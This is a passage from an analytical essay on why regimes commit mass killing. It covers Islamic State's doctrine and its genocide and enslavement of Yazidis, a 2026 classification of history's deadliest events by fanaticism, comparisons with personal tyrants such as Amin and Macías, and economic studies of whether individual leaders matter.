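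In the countryside, too, personal motives seem to have mattered more than doctrine. The article in E-International Relations describes interviews with 58 former low-level cadres. Some repeated the regime's slogans, but they more often attributed their killings to fear for themselves and their families, grudges from before the war, and hopes of promotion. Like the German policemen who testified about Józefów, they had reasons to play down what they once believed. Their claims about grudges are more credible than their claims about fear, because a grudge doesn't excuse killing.

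The interviewees also said that being visibly brutal improved a man's chances of promotion. If so, a guard who hated the work and one who enjoyed it would have behaved in much the same way. The court convicted nobody below Duch, so it never had to decide which guards enjoyed the work.

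## Islamic State: rule by apocalyptic religious doctrine

Islamic State published rulings on whom its members could kill, enslave or tax, and supported them with quotations from the Koran and medieval jurists, whereas the Khmer Rouge leaders kept their decision to kill secret even from Duch. Islamic State declared a caliphate, a state claiming authority over all Muslims, in June 2014, after capturing the Iraqi city of Mosul, and lost its last village in Syria in March 2019. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, an Iraqi with a doctorate in Koranic studies, led it throughout. Because so many of its rules survive, we can compare its doctrine with its members' actions more closely than we can for the other regimes.

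### Courts, taxes and categories of people

*The legal foundations of the Islamic State* (Revkin, 2016) draws on interviews with 82 Syrians and Iraqis and a collection of 279 punishments. Islamic State held that God had already made the law, so laws passed by parliaments were a form of idolatry. One man recalled a sign at its court in Aleppo that banned dogs and lawyers. For matters the Koran does not mention, such as speeding and exhaust fumes, the leaders used a medieval doctrine that gave them a lot of discretion to make rules for the public good, as long as those rules did not contradict scripture.

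Ordinary police ran checkpoints and issued traffic tickets, while the religious police, the *hisba*, enforced prayer times and destroyed cigarettes and musical instruments. Theft was the most common offence in Revkin's collection (51 cases), followed by apostasy (43) and adultery (33). The published penalties included amputation for theft, stoning for married adulterers and death for apostates. Some residents still preferred these courts to the corrupt ones they replaced. A man from Deir Ezzor told Revkin that he rejected the ideology but said the judges did not take bribes.

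How the group treated people depended largely on how its scholars classified them.

| Group | Classification | What the rulings prescribed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient Sunnis | Muslims | A tax on income and savings, traditionally 2.5 per cent | Harsh policing, but no campaign of mass killing |
| Christians | "People of the Book" | A poll tax of one to four gold dinars, depending on wealth | Some stayed and paid in Raqqa, but nearly all fled Mosul |
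| Shia Muslims | Apostates | Repentance or death | Fighters shot as many as 1,700 mostly Shia recruits near Tikrit in June 2014 |
| Yazidis | Pagans | Conversion, or else death or slavery | Mass executions and enslavement |

In Mosul, a mostly Sunni city, households surveyed for *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation* reported about 0.6 deaths per 1,000 people a month under Islamic State rule, and 10.8 during the battle to retake the city. The killing under its rule was therefore selective, as we would expect if doctrine guided it.

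But leaders could stretch the categories when it suited them. In August 2014 fighters killed at least 700 members of the Shaitat, a Sunni tribe in eastern Syria that had revolted, and called them apostates. When the group burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive, its scholars justified this as equal retribution for air strikes. Revkin reports that one of its judges was removed and put on trial after objecting to the ruling. An official of al-Qaeda in Yemen, who shared much of the group's theology, called the burning deviant. In these cases leaders may well have acted for revenge or security and worked out the legal reasoning afterward.

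### The attack on the Yazidis

The Yazidis follow an ancient religion with elements of Zoroastrianism, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. They revere a Peacock Angel, whom hostile Muslims have long identified with Satan. About 400,000 of them lived around Mount Sinjar in northern Iraq when Islamic State attacked on 3 August 2014. Tens of thousands fled up the mountain and were trapped there without water in temperatures above 50°C. Fighters executed many of the men they caught and carried off women and children.

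Cetorelli, Sasson and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality and kidnapping estimates for the Yazidi population*, surveyed 1,300 randomly chosen households in camps for displaced people. The 988 Yazidi households from Sinjar reported 43 deaths and 83 kidnappings. Scaled up to the whole community, these figures give about 3,100 dead and 6,800 kidnapped, with plausible ranges of 2,100 to 4,400 and 4,200 to 10,800. Fighters executed nearly half of the dead. The rest died on Mount Sinjar from thirst, hunger or injuries, and about 93 per cent of those were children.

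The combined estimate of 9,900 people killed or kidnapped is probably too low, because nobody was left to report on families that had disappeared entirely. If there were as many of these families as there were families who were all captured but had a member who later escaped, the total would be 12,900.

The survey's other 312 households, which included Sunnis, Christians and members of the Shabak minority, reported one killing and two kidnappings. Some of these households may have had more warning, so the gap can't be attributed to doctrine alone.

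Islamic State had a military reason to capture Sinjar, which lies on the road from Mosul to Syria. That explains why the group attacked, but not why it then registered thousands of Yazidi women and children and distributed them among its fighters. Hostility to the Yazidis also predated the campaign. In 2007, truck bombs widely blamed on the group's predecessor killed several hundred of them.

For *Victory, Violations, and Investment*, Vale (2024) interviewed 22 women who had survived Islamic State captivity. Six said that after their families converted, fighters let them live together in villages the group controlled, but only until the spring of 2015. A Jew could not escape Hitler's racial laws by converting, and the Khmer Rouge did not offer Vietnamese children a way to become Khmer. Islamic State made its offer under threat of death, but the offer still suggests that religion mattered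 more to the group than descent did.

### Slavery as a religious duty

In October 2014 the group's English-language magazine, *Dabiq*, published an article called "The Revival of Slavery Before the Hour". It reported that religious students had studied the Yazidis before the attack to decide whether they were pagans by origin or lapsed Muslims. The distinction mattered because, by its account, most jurists forbade enslaving women who had left Islam but allowed enslaving pagan women. The students decided that the Yazidis had never been Muslims. The state then took a fifth of the captives, and the fighters who had captured Sinjar shared the rest.

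The article treated the return of slavery as a possible sign that Judgment Day was near, and warned that any Muslim who denied or mocked slavery's place in religious law would become an apostate. It appeared two months after the attack and could have been an excuse written afterwards, but Vale notes that the group had issued an edict with a scholarly case against the Yazidis while the attack was under way.

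Captives passed through holding sites, where officials recorded their names, ages and appearance, and then through slave markets. One wage slip shows that a fighter received an extra $50 a month for each wife and $50 for each slave. A pamphlet of late 2014 permitted sex with girls who had not reached puberty and forbade owners to separate a mother from her young children. Another edict ordered owners to be kind to their captives. Guards separated mothers from children anyway, partly because young women without children sold for more.

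Revkin and Wood (2021), in *The Islamic State's Pattern of Sexual Violence*, argue that ideology explains which forms of violence the group authorised and against whom. The group authorised sexual slavery and child marriage. The gang rape of Yazidi women and the forced marriage of Sunni women broke its rules, but many commanders tolerated both. Doctrine therefore explains the slave system much better than it explains the violence that broke the group's rules.

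Other scholars thought slavery was a tactic to recruit young men (The World, 2021). Vale finds that the group's central media did not advertise sex to recruits, though one pamphlet called slave ownership a mercy for men who could not afford to marry. The group punished members who sold captives back to their families. A leadership interested only in money would have encouraged such sales, because relatives paid well. Many members sold captives back anyway as the caliphate collapsed.

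### Prophecy and the town of Dabiq

HuffPost's *What Does the Islamic State Actually Believe* draws on William McCants's book *The ISIS Apocalypse* (2015) to describe how the movement's beliefs about the end of the world changed. Abu Ayyub al-Masri, who helped to found the group's predecessor in 2006, expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure, to appear very soon. According to McCants, he hurried to declare an Islamic state for the Mahdi to lead, although it could barely hold any territory. His chief judge complained to al-Qaeda's leaders that he was basing decisions on this belief. By the time American and Iraqi forces killed him in 2010, the movement was close to defeat. A cynic would have had little reason to take such risks, so this is the best evidence that belief in prophecy guided a damaging decision.

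Al-Masri's successors spoke less about the Mahdi and more about the caliphate. From 2014 they also promoted a prophecy that Muslims would defeat "Rome" near Dabiq, a small town in northern Syria, and then conquer Constantinople. They named their magazine after the town. That summer their fighters captured it from Sunni rebels, killing forty, and held it against a counterattack. Brookings' *ISIS fantasies of an apocalyptic showdown in northern Syria* quotes a Syrian opposition leader who considered the town militarily unimportant.

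The capture of Dabiq is weaker evidence of belief in the prophecy than it looks. The group was already advancing through that part of Aleppo province, and it gained a useful symbol while losing few men. It lost far more, probably over a thousand, that winter in its failed siege of Kobani, a Kurdish town that has no part in the prophecy.

Dabiq's fall is also hard to interpret. *Apocalypse delayed* (McCants, 2016) reports that the group's confidence of 2014 had started to fade by spring 2015, when it suggested in its magazine that the great battle might come later. As Turkish-backed rebels approached in October 2016, the group wrote in its newsletter that this could not be the promised battle because other prophecies had to come true first. The town fell within hours. McCants thinks the leaders may have used the prophecy cynically, or may have changed their interpretation as other apocalyptic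 groups do. Both would have led them to retreat, since even sincere believers could give up the town if they thought God had fixed the outcome but not the date.

### Former officers and new recruits

Several of the group's commanders had served Saddam Hussein, whose regime was not especially religious. The best known is Haji Bakr, a former colonel in air-defence intelligence, who helped to make al-Baghdadi leader in 2010 and planned the expansion into Syria. Syrian rebels killed him in January 2014. In *Der Spiegel* the following year, the journalist Christoph Reuter described the papers from his house, which included detailed plans for spying on villages and finding secrets to use for blackmail. The rebels found no Koran in the house. Reuter concluded that men like Haji Bakr used other people's fanaticism as a tool.

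The American scholar Craig Whiteside disputes this, arguing that most of these officers had joined the jihadist movement years earlier and rose within it as committed members. Reports also described Abu Ali al-Anbari, al-Baghdadi's deputy, as one of Saddam's officers, but later research identified him as a preacher who had taught jihadist ideas in the 1990s. Haji Bakr's papers show where he had learned to run a police state, but they do not explain why he wanted one. Katsafanas's point that fanatics can plan very well also applies here.

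The evidence on ordinary recruits comes from forms that foreigners filled in when they entered Syria. One of the 23 questions was about their knowledge of religious law. WORLD's *Recruits coming to ISIS with limited knowledge of Islam* describes an Associated Press analysis of about 3,000 of these forms. Some 70 per cent of the recruits had only basic knowledge, the lowest option, and about 5 per cent counted as advanced students. In more than 4,000 records, *The Caliphate's Global Workforce* (Dodwell, Milton and Rassler, 2016) found that recruits with the most religious knowledge were the least likely to volunteer for suicide attacks.

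These recruits could not have worked out the rules on slavery from medieval texts, but they could still have been certain that the caliph's scholars had done so correctly. A new convert to a cause may be more trusting than someone who knows how much scholars disagree. The forms are therefore good evidence that the recruits lacked deep religious learning, but poor evidence that they lacked conviction. We also can't infer anything from them about al-Baghdadi or about Iraqis who joined at home.

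### Graeme Wood and his critics

In "What ISIS Really Wants", published in *The Atlantic* in March 2015, the journalist Graeme Wood argued that Western leaders misunderstood the group because they assumed its religion was a pretext. He wrote that its members followed a coherent reading of early Islamic texts, and that their beliefs about the caliphate and the apocalypse helped to predict their actions. Most controversially, he called the group "very Islamic".

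Caner Dagli, a scholar of Islam, replied in the same magazine that Wood had made the group look more faithful to the texts than the vast majority of Muslims, who also take scripture seriously but read it through centuries of interpretation. More than 120 Muslim scholars had already told al-Baghdadi in a September 2014 letter that Islam now forbade slavery by universal consensus and that Muslims should treat Yazidis as People of the Book. Fadel similarly argued in *Experts weigh in (part 4)*, from a Brookings series on the group's use of scripture, that the group's claim to be the only legitimate Islamic territory contradicts the last millennium of Muslim legal thought.

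These objections to the group's theology are strong, but they do not show that its leaders were insincere. Many Soviet officials believed Lysenko's theories even though they were bad biology. The journalist Mehdi Hasan's reply in the *New Statesman* is more relevant to the question of motive. He cited terrorism researchers who thought anger, friendship and a search for identity drew people in more than theology did. He also cited Didier François, a French hostage who said his captors talked about politics rather than scripture and would not even give him a Koran.

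Hasan and Wood could both be right, because Hasan's evidence is mostly about recruits and guards, while Wood's best evidence is about what the leadership announced and then did. Wood's argument is convincing on the Yazidis, whom the group treated closely in line with its published categories. It is less convincing on Dabiq, where the group did not stand and fight despite the prophecy he emphasised.

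### Slave owners in court

A United Nations inquiry found in 2016 that Islamic State had committed genocide against the Yazidis, and German courts have since tried individual slave owners. In July 2026 the Munich Higher Regional Court announced that it had convicted a married couple of genocide, though the convictions could still be appealed (*Criminal proceedings against Twana H.S. and Asia R.A*, 2026). The couple had enslaved two Yazidi girls, one about six and the other twelve, and Twana H.S. raped both. The judges found that the couple wanted to help destroy the Yazidi community, in line with the group's ideology, and knew that the community might reject girls who had had sexual contact with outsiders.

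According to SJAC's *Inside the Twana H.S. and Asia R.A. Trial #35* (2026), an unofficial summary of the judgment, the court found that religion was the main reason for the girls' enslavement and rejected age and gender as separate grounds of persecution. But the judge also described Twana H.S. as narcissistic, with little empathy and fantasies of power. Asia R.A. wanted a slave as a wedding gift and later agreed to a second because she did not want her husband to take another wife. Genocidal intent can exist alongside such personal motives, as it could in Cambodia.

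The couple poured hot water over the younger girl and made her stand on one leg for long periods. No ruling required this, and it went against the edict on kindness. In an earlier case, an owner tied a five-year-old girl to a railing in the midday sun for wetting her mattress, and she died. JURIST's *Germany court sentences Islamic State woman to 10 years in prison* (2021) reports that his wife did nothing to save her. The owner seems to have acted out of anger and indifference, though we cannot rule out pleasure. Vale describes a video with clearer evidence of enjoyment, in which fighters at a slave market joke about prices and the girls' eye colour.

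The leaders kept captives too. Vale writes that Haji Abdullah, the senior judge who recorded and distributed Yazidi women in 2014, reportedly enslaved and raped captives. He became caliph after al-Baghdadi's death in 2019. US officials told the parents of Kayla Mueller, an American aid worker, that al-Baghdadi had repeatedly raped her. The group's doctrine required members to accept slavery as lawful, but owning slaves was optional. Both men may have sincerely believed that God permitted what they did, but that belief does not explain why they wanted to do it.

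## Death tolls of personal tyrannies and ideological regimes

The regimes in the preceding case studies all had official doctrines, so we can learn little from them about how many people a cruel ruler kills without one. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026), David Althaus and his co-authors classified the deadliest events since 1800 by motive and judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst.

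### How the 2026 count works

They began with 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, so a few decisions about the largest events largely determine the result. They attribute eight of the ten to fanaticism, including Stalin's and Mao's regimes, the Second World War (which they split into three entries), and two nineteenth-century wars in China: the Taiping Rebellion, led by a self-proclaimed messiah, and the Dungan Revolt of Chinese Muslims. The other two are Leopold II's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states.

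Althaus and his co-authors count an event as fanatical only if it involved totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism. They call fanaticism a "major driver" if they judge that it was among the handful of most important causes, even if it was not the main one. A ruler's personality, which they list among the other causes of atrocities, could be a major driver of the same event. They think fanaticism was plausibly the single most important cause only in some cases, especially the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

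For events with more than 500,000 deaths, they also added up the deaths by motive and by type of regime.

| Events above 500,000 deaths | Deaths | Share of 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Neither category | 39 million | 15% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies and non-state groups | 24 million | 10% |

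The figure of 40 million covers all the deaths not attributed to fanaticism, including those of the First World War, which no single cruel ruler caused. Anyone who uses the table to compare ideology with rulers' character will therefore overestimate both the deaths due to character alone and the precision of the comparison.

These totals also include soldiers who died in battle, not only victims of mass killing. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and Leopold's Congo, three nineteenth-century events with poor records, they include deaths from hunger and disease too. Althaus and his co-authors think that direct violence caused about half of the deaths in the two Chinese wars. The Taiping total also includes people killed by the government's armies, which massacred suspected rebels.

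The death toll of the Dungan Revolt is especially uncertain. Some lists put it at 10 million, but the popular historian Matthew White estimates 640,000, according to a table compiled by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. Using White's figure would remove the revolt from the ten worst but lower the fanatical share only from 69 to 68 per cent, so the general finding does not depend on which estimate is used.

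### Intended and unintended deaths

Althaus and his co-authors left out deaths they considered unintended. They want to know what powerful people will do as technology gives them more control over the world, and they argue that intentional killing reveals terminal preferences, the things people want for their own sake. The law also distinguishes by intent, punishing murder more severely than manslaughter.

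People kill intentionally for money, land or power as well as for ideology, so it isn't circular, despite what some critics think, to select intentional killings and then find ideology behind them. Intentional killers also need not have wanted the deaths for their own sake. Leopold's agents, for example, cut off workers' hands to get more rubber, and would presumably have stopped if mutilation had reduced the harvest.

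The line between intended and unintended deaths is also hard to apply consistently. Althaus and his co-authors include starvation in the Congo partly because Leopold's agents could have foreseen it. They exclude the Great Leap famine, which they estimate killed about 30 million people, because they consider those deaths unintended. But Mao knew about the starvation while it was happening, so by the same standard at least some of those deaths belong in the count.

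Whether foreseeable deaths are counted also affects the totals for other regimes. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about 6 million civilians and the Germans about 11 million. When he adds foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps, the Soviet figure rises by half, to 9 million, and the German figure only to 12 million.

We can check how much the 2026 result depends on excluding the Great Leap famine by adding it to the total, first as a fanatical event and then as a non-fanatical one. The last row also adds the famines in British India, which killed up to 30 million people and were excluded for the same reason as the Great Leap famine.

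| Treatment of famines | Fanatical deaths | All deaths | Fanatical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 174 million | 253 million | 69% |
| Great Leap added as fanatical | 204 million | 283 million | 72% |
| Great Leap added as non-fanatical | 174 million | 283 million | 61% |
| Great Leap and British India added as non-fanatical | 174 million | 313 million | 56% |

Fanatical actors account for most of the deaths in every row. Their share would still be 56 per cent if we used the highest common estimate for the Great Leap, 55 million deaths, and counted all of them as non-fanatical. The finding that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence therefore doesn't depend much on how we classify famines.

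Excluding famines also affects the comparison between belief and character, though less obviously. A callous ruler can kill people without wanting them dead, by ignoring them when he could easily save them. Leaving out those deaths removes some of the best evidence of what callousness does.

### Five tyrants without much doctrine

Scholars usually explain the killings by four later dictators, like those in Leopold's Congo, by fear, greed or cruelty rather than by a systematic doctrine. Idi Amin, an army officer, seized power in Uganda in 1971 and ruled until Tanzanian troops drove him out in 1979. Francisco Macías Nguema was the first president of Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony in Central Africa. Jean-Bédel Bokassa ruled the Central African Republic and crowned himself emperor in 1977, and Rafael Trujillo dominated the Dominican Republic for three decades.

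The table compares them with four communist regimes. The percentages are rough because each divides a disputed death toll by the approximate population during the ruler's time in power.

| Regime | Deaths | Population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold II, Congo (1885–1908) | 1–15 million | 10–30 million | 10–50% |
| Amin, Uganda (1971–79) | 80,000–500,000 | 10 million | 0.8–5% |
| Macías, Equatorial Guinea (1968–79) | 20,000–80,000 | 300,000 | 7–27% |
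| Trujillo, Dominican Republic (1930–61) | 12,000–50,000 | 1.5 million | 0.8–3% |
| Bokassa, Central African Republic (1966–79) | Hundreds to a few thousand | 2 million | Under 0.2% |
| Stalin, Soviet Union | 6–20 million | 160 million | 4–13% |
| Mao, China, without the famine | 10 million | 650 million | 1.5% |
| Mao, China, with the famine | 40 million | 650 million | 6% |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | 1.5–2.2 million | 8 million | 19–28% |
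| Hoxha, Albania | 5,000–6,000 | 2 million | 0.3% |

The International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation, estimated that Amin's regime killed at least 80,000 people and more likely about 300,000. Ugandan exiles estimated 500,000. The lower figure for Stalin is Snyder's and the higher one is White's. White attributes 40 million deaths to Mao, which leaves about 10 million other deaths if the famine killed 30 million. The low figure for Trujillo covers only the massacre of Haitians he ordered in 1937, and the high one is a common estimate for his whole rule.

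The Congo had no census under Leopold, so estimates of the dead depend on guesses about how many people lived there before he took over. Much of the loss came from epidemics, which his forced-labour system made worse. White's figure of 10 million is in the middle of the range.

The evidence on Macías's death toll is also limited. Executed Today, a history blog, says he killed or drove out most of the population, but this combines the dead with a much larger number of refugees. Alejandro Artucio (1979), who observed Macías's trial for the International Commission of Jurists, thought it was fair but criticised it for involving so few of those responsible for the regime. A trial of a few men could hardly establish how many people had died across the country.

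The ideological regimes killed far more people in absolute numbers. Even on the highest estimates, Amin, Macías, Trujillo and Bokassa together killed fewer people than Stalin's police shot in 1937 and 1938. The difference is much smaller as a share of population. Excluding deaths from China's famine, Amin's regime may have killed a larger share of Ugandans in eight years than Mao's did of Chinese in 27, and the highest estimates for Macías are close to those for the Khmer Rouge. Hoxha killed a smaller share than any of the personal tyrants except Bokassa.

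We can't judge from these cases how deadly a typical personal tyrant is, because these tyrants are famous for their killings. Many dictators with little doctrine killed relatively few people, and such tables leave them out. Very small countries are also more likely to have extreme percentages. If a ruler murdered 30,000 people, the victims would be one in ten of Macías's subjects but about one in 20,000 of Mao's.

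Trujillo is a doubtful example of a ruler without an ideology. He promoted the idea that Haitians were a racial threat to the nation, and most of his victims in 1937 were Haitians or Dominicans of Haitian descent. He may have used the idea cynically, but it determined who died. Macías, by contrast, seems to have acted out of fear of anyone able to replace him. Many of his victims belonged to his own ethnic group, the Fang, and included teachers, officials and other educated people. By 1974 more than two-thirds of the members of the 1968 assembly had reportedly disappeared.

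Death tolls also miss much of the harm that sadism can do. In April 1979 Bokassa's guards arrested schoolchildren after protests against expensive compulsory uniforms, and about 100 children died. A commission of African judges concluded that he had almost certainly taken part himself. This is better evidence of personal cruelty than anything historians have found about Stalin, who killed far more people. A ruler who enjoyed making people suffer could also keep his victims alive, and a death toll would then understate the harm he did.

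### Population, state capacity and war

Whether to compare absolute deaths or deaths as a share of the population depends on why a ruler kills. If he wants to remove a class or an ethnic group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, the number of victims grows in proportion to the country's size. If he only wants to prevent a coup, the number may not grow as fast, because a country ten times as large doesn't necessarily have ten times as many generals who could overthrow him. At the 3 per cent rate the jurists thought likely for Amin, a tyrant in Mao's China would have killed nearly 20 million people, but one with Amin's fears might have killed far fewer.

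A ruler also needs people and equipment to kill on this scale. Stalin had a nationwide police force, railways and a system of camps. Macías inherited a small administration and destroyed much of it by killing its staff or driving them abroad. Amin's army was large enough to terrorise Uganda but collapsed within months when Tanzania invaded.

State capacity, though, may partly depend on a ruler's doctrine and character, so it would be a mistake to subtract its effect as if it were a separate cause. Communist doctrine helped Stalin and Mao build parties that reached into villages and factories, which made mass killing easier. A personal tyrant who distrusts every competent official may weaken his own state. A ruler can also get the necessary capacity without a doctrine, as Leopold did with foreign officers, modern rifles and companies that had an interest in forced labour.

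Most of the deaths in the 2026 count occurred in or around wars, which makes them harder to attribute. Nazi Germany killed relatively few people before September 1939, and most of its later victims lived outside Germany, so its death toll as a percentage of the German population would mean little. Hitler's doctrine called for conquering land in the east, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for the war in Europe. It is less clear that we should attribute every death in that war to fanaticism, including the deaths of German civilians in Allied bombing.

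In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, the economist Eswaran (2021) tried to separate some of these influences statistically. He collected 363 atrocities between 1800 and 2020 that each killed at least 1,000 people. Unlike Althaus and his co-authors, he left out soldiers killed in battle but included famines that governments deliberately let happen. He then estimated how the number of deaths varied with religion, ethnicity and political system, controlling for population, the duration of the killing, war and differences in technology.

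Eswaran found that death tolls were higher when killers and victims differed in religion. Ethnic differences were associated with higher death tolls only when the killers were targeting a particular group. This supports the view that how people divide "us" from "them" matters even after allowing for population and war. But the results are correlations, and they mostly concern how many people die once an atrocity has begun. Eswaran also had no measure of rulers' personalities, so he could not test whether cruel leaders made these atrocities worse.

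### The same deaths under both explanations

Althaus and his co-authors classified events by motive and type of regime, not by the ruler's character. But they also describe Hitler, Stalin and Mao as having highly elevated dark traits. If someone applied the "major driver" rule to malevolent rulers, the same killings would also count as evidence for malevolence as an explanation.

The overlap is large. Snyder's 11 million for the Germans, White's 20 million for Stalin and the 10 million for Mao without the famine add up to 41 million, slightly more than all the deaths attributed to non-fanatical actors in the 2026 count. This total excludes battle deaths in the war Hitler started. That count attributes 174 million deaths to fanatical actors, 138 million of them under totalitarian regimes, and lists Hitler, Stalin and Mao among the founders of the worst of those regimes.

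To separate the two explanations, we would need cases of large atrocities under fanatics who were not malevolent. The Taiping Rebellion is the most promising candidate because its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus and began without a state behind him. But in 1856 he turned on his most powerful lieutenant, and the purge that followed killed thousands of the movement's own members. Althaus and his co-authors also suspect that people who believe they are God's son or messenger tend to be narcissistic. If they are right, Hong is not a clear case of a fanatic without dark traits.

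The count is therefore good evidence that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths, but almost no evidence that fanaticism contributed more than malevolence did, or that as many people would have died under kinder rulers with the same doctrines.

### Conquest without ideology

In a published exchange about *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader objected that people can commit enormous atrocities without much ideology. He argued that the Mongols wanted an empire and did not think their enemies were evil. In his view, removing fanaticism might have stopped Hitler but would not have stopped Genghis Khan.

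The Mongol conquests are missing from the count only because it starts in 1800. In Muehlhauser's table they killed 37.5 million people, or 9.5 per cent of everyone alive, compared with 2.9 per cent for the Second World War. The estimate is very uncertain, since medieval chroniclers exaggerated and tax registers may have shrunk only because officials could no longer count everyone. Still, conquest would feature much more prominently in a list that began in 1200, which would also include the campaigns of Timur, a Central Asian conqueror to whom White attributes 17 million deaths.

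Genghis Khan may have had religious motives. According to some scholars, he came to believe that the supreme god Tengri had destined him to rule, and he treated anyone who rejected his right to world power as an enemy. But the early Mongol empire tolerated many religions, and its armies generally massacred cities that resisted and spared many that surrendered, whatever their inhabitants believed. A sense of divine mission may explain why he wanted to conquer the world, but the massacres look more like a way to frighten other cities into surrendering.

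The reader thinks that atrocities come mainly from imbalances of power. Eswaran's paper contains a simple model that helps to compare this idea with the essay's emphasis on beliefs. Two groups fight over land. The first group's fighting effort is θ times as effective as the second's, and each group has a level of spite, β, which measures how much it minds the other side having the land. When both sides choose their efforts to suit themselves, the proportion of civilians who die on the second side, divided by the proportion who die on the first, is

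R = θ × (1 + β₁) / (1 + β₂).

Suppose the first group fights three times as effectively and neither side feels any spite. Then R is 3, so the weaker side loses three times as large a share of its civilians. If the stronger side dislikes its enemy having the land as much as it values having the land for itself (β₁ = 1), R doubles to 6. In the model, unequal power is enough to make civilian losses unequal, and spite multiplies the effect. This follows from Eswaran's assumptions and is not a finding about real wars. The model covers only accidental civilian deaths, though he suggests an army might target civilians deliberately to increase its advantage.

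The essay also argues that evenly matched powers may fight longer and more destructive wars. It cites the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant and, according to the essay, wars between states and mass atrocities were unusually rare. But those years also included the Rwandan genocide and the Second Congo War, which killed 3.8 million people by White's estimate. American dominance did little to protect people in either place, so the period is weak evidence that the values of the strongest power matter most.

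### Colonial and anti-communist killing

Another complaint is that the count makes liberal and colonial states look better than they were. Its starting date excludes most of the deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people, and most of the conquest of the Americas. Its rule about intent excludes the famines in British India. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that colonialism and free-market ideology made those famines worse, but they do not think Britain engineered them.

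Eswaran's broader definition gives colonial killing more weight. He finds that atrocities in settler colonies had higher death tolls, especially during decolonisation after 1945. More democratic governments were generally associated with fewer deaths, but not after the Second World War. This is consistent with the 2026 estimate that democracies caused less than 3 per cent of all deaths, because democracies can account for a small part of a total dominated by deaths under Hitler, Stalin and Mao and still have a poor record in particular wars and colonies.

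In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its civilian allies murdered between 500,000 and one million alleged communists, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States. White's lower estimate of 400,000 would put the massacre below the threshold for the 2026 breakdown by motive. But even a million deaths would be just 0.4 per cent of the total, so a mistake here would hardly change the percentages.

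How these killings are classified matters more than their number. One of the essay's authors has replied that they were largely the result of fanaticism, because anti-communists saw the Cold War as a struggle between good and evil that justified any means. This is plausible for some of the killers and officials involved. The essay similarly finds an element of fanaticism in its two non-fanatical cases: colonial racism in the Congo and fervent nationalism in the First World War. But if fanaticism is defined this broadly, few large atrocities will fall outside it, and we will learn less about what distinguishes the worst regimes from the finding that most deaths involved fanaticism.

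## How much individual leaders change the risk of mass killing

Even if Idi Amin's regime killed 300,000 people, another ruler of Uganda in the 1970s might also have killed some. Economists face the same difficulty when they credit dictators with growth. According to NYU DRI's *Our Research*, an index of work from an institute at New York University, William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what that leader contributed, even assuming that leaders do affect growth.

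Leaders also do not come to power at random. A civil war may bring a guerrilla commander to power and also give any ruler a reason to massacre the other side's villagers. Commanders would then have a worse record than lawyers even if a lawyer would have given the same orders. Hoeffler (2016) reports in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* that about 93 per cent of mass atrocities since 1900 happened during civil wars. She writes of "correlates" rather than causes because few cross-country studies deal with such problems.

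Future leaders choose many of the experiences that researchers study. *Studying Leaders and Elites* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2020) points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of an experience from whatever led someone to seek it. If a former rebel orders massacres, fighting may have hardened him, or he may have joined the rebels because he already liked violence.

### Heart attacks and missed shots

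One way to isolate a leader's effect is to study leaders whose departure had nothing to do with politics. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy, so a lasting change in growth after many of them is evidence that the leaders themselves mattered.

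For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They squared the difference and divided it by the squared difference that ordinary fluctuations would produce in that country. The average over all Z deaths is

J = (1/Z) × Σ (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ² / T),

where σ² is the normal yearly variance of the country's growth and T is five years. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.31 for all leaders, 1.62 for autocrats and 1.00 for democrats. Among autocrats, the effect was clear for the nine who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken found none for the 15 whose countries had them. This supports the view that a ruler's personal qualities matter most where nobody can restrain him.

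Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. The test therefore shows that leaders matter, but not which ones or why. *Leader Value Added* also points out this limitation.

In a later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassinations that succeeded with attempts that failed. Luck often decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. The failed attempts therefore suggest what would have happened if the murdered leaders had lived. Jones and Olken looked at the effects on political institutions and war. Countries were more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on one failed.

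Neither paper measured mass killing. The 2005 paper looked for changes in armed conflict and found none, though Jones and Olken warn that wars may be too rare for their test to detect an effect. Mass killings are rarer still. At the rate they began in the second half of the twentieth century, we would expect fewer than two in total in the five years before each of the 57 deaths, and fewer than two in total in the five years after. That is too few to detect even a large effect of leaders.

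### Revolutionary leaders

Chance deaths of leaders give too few cases, so other researchers compare types of leader and try to account for circumstances. In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, Kim (2016) examined 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. He argued that revolutions bring to power people who are unusually committed to a doctrine, willing to take risks and used to violence, and who often command a loyal party or army.

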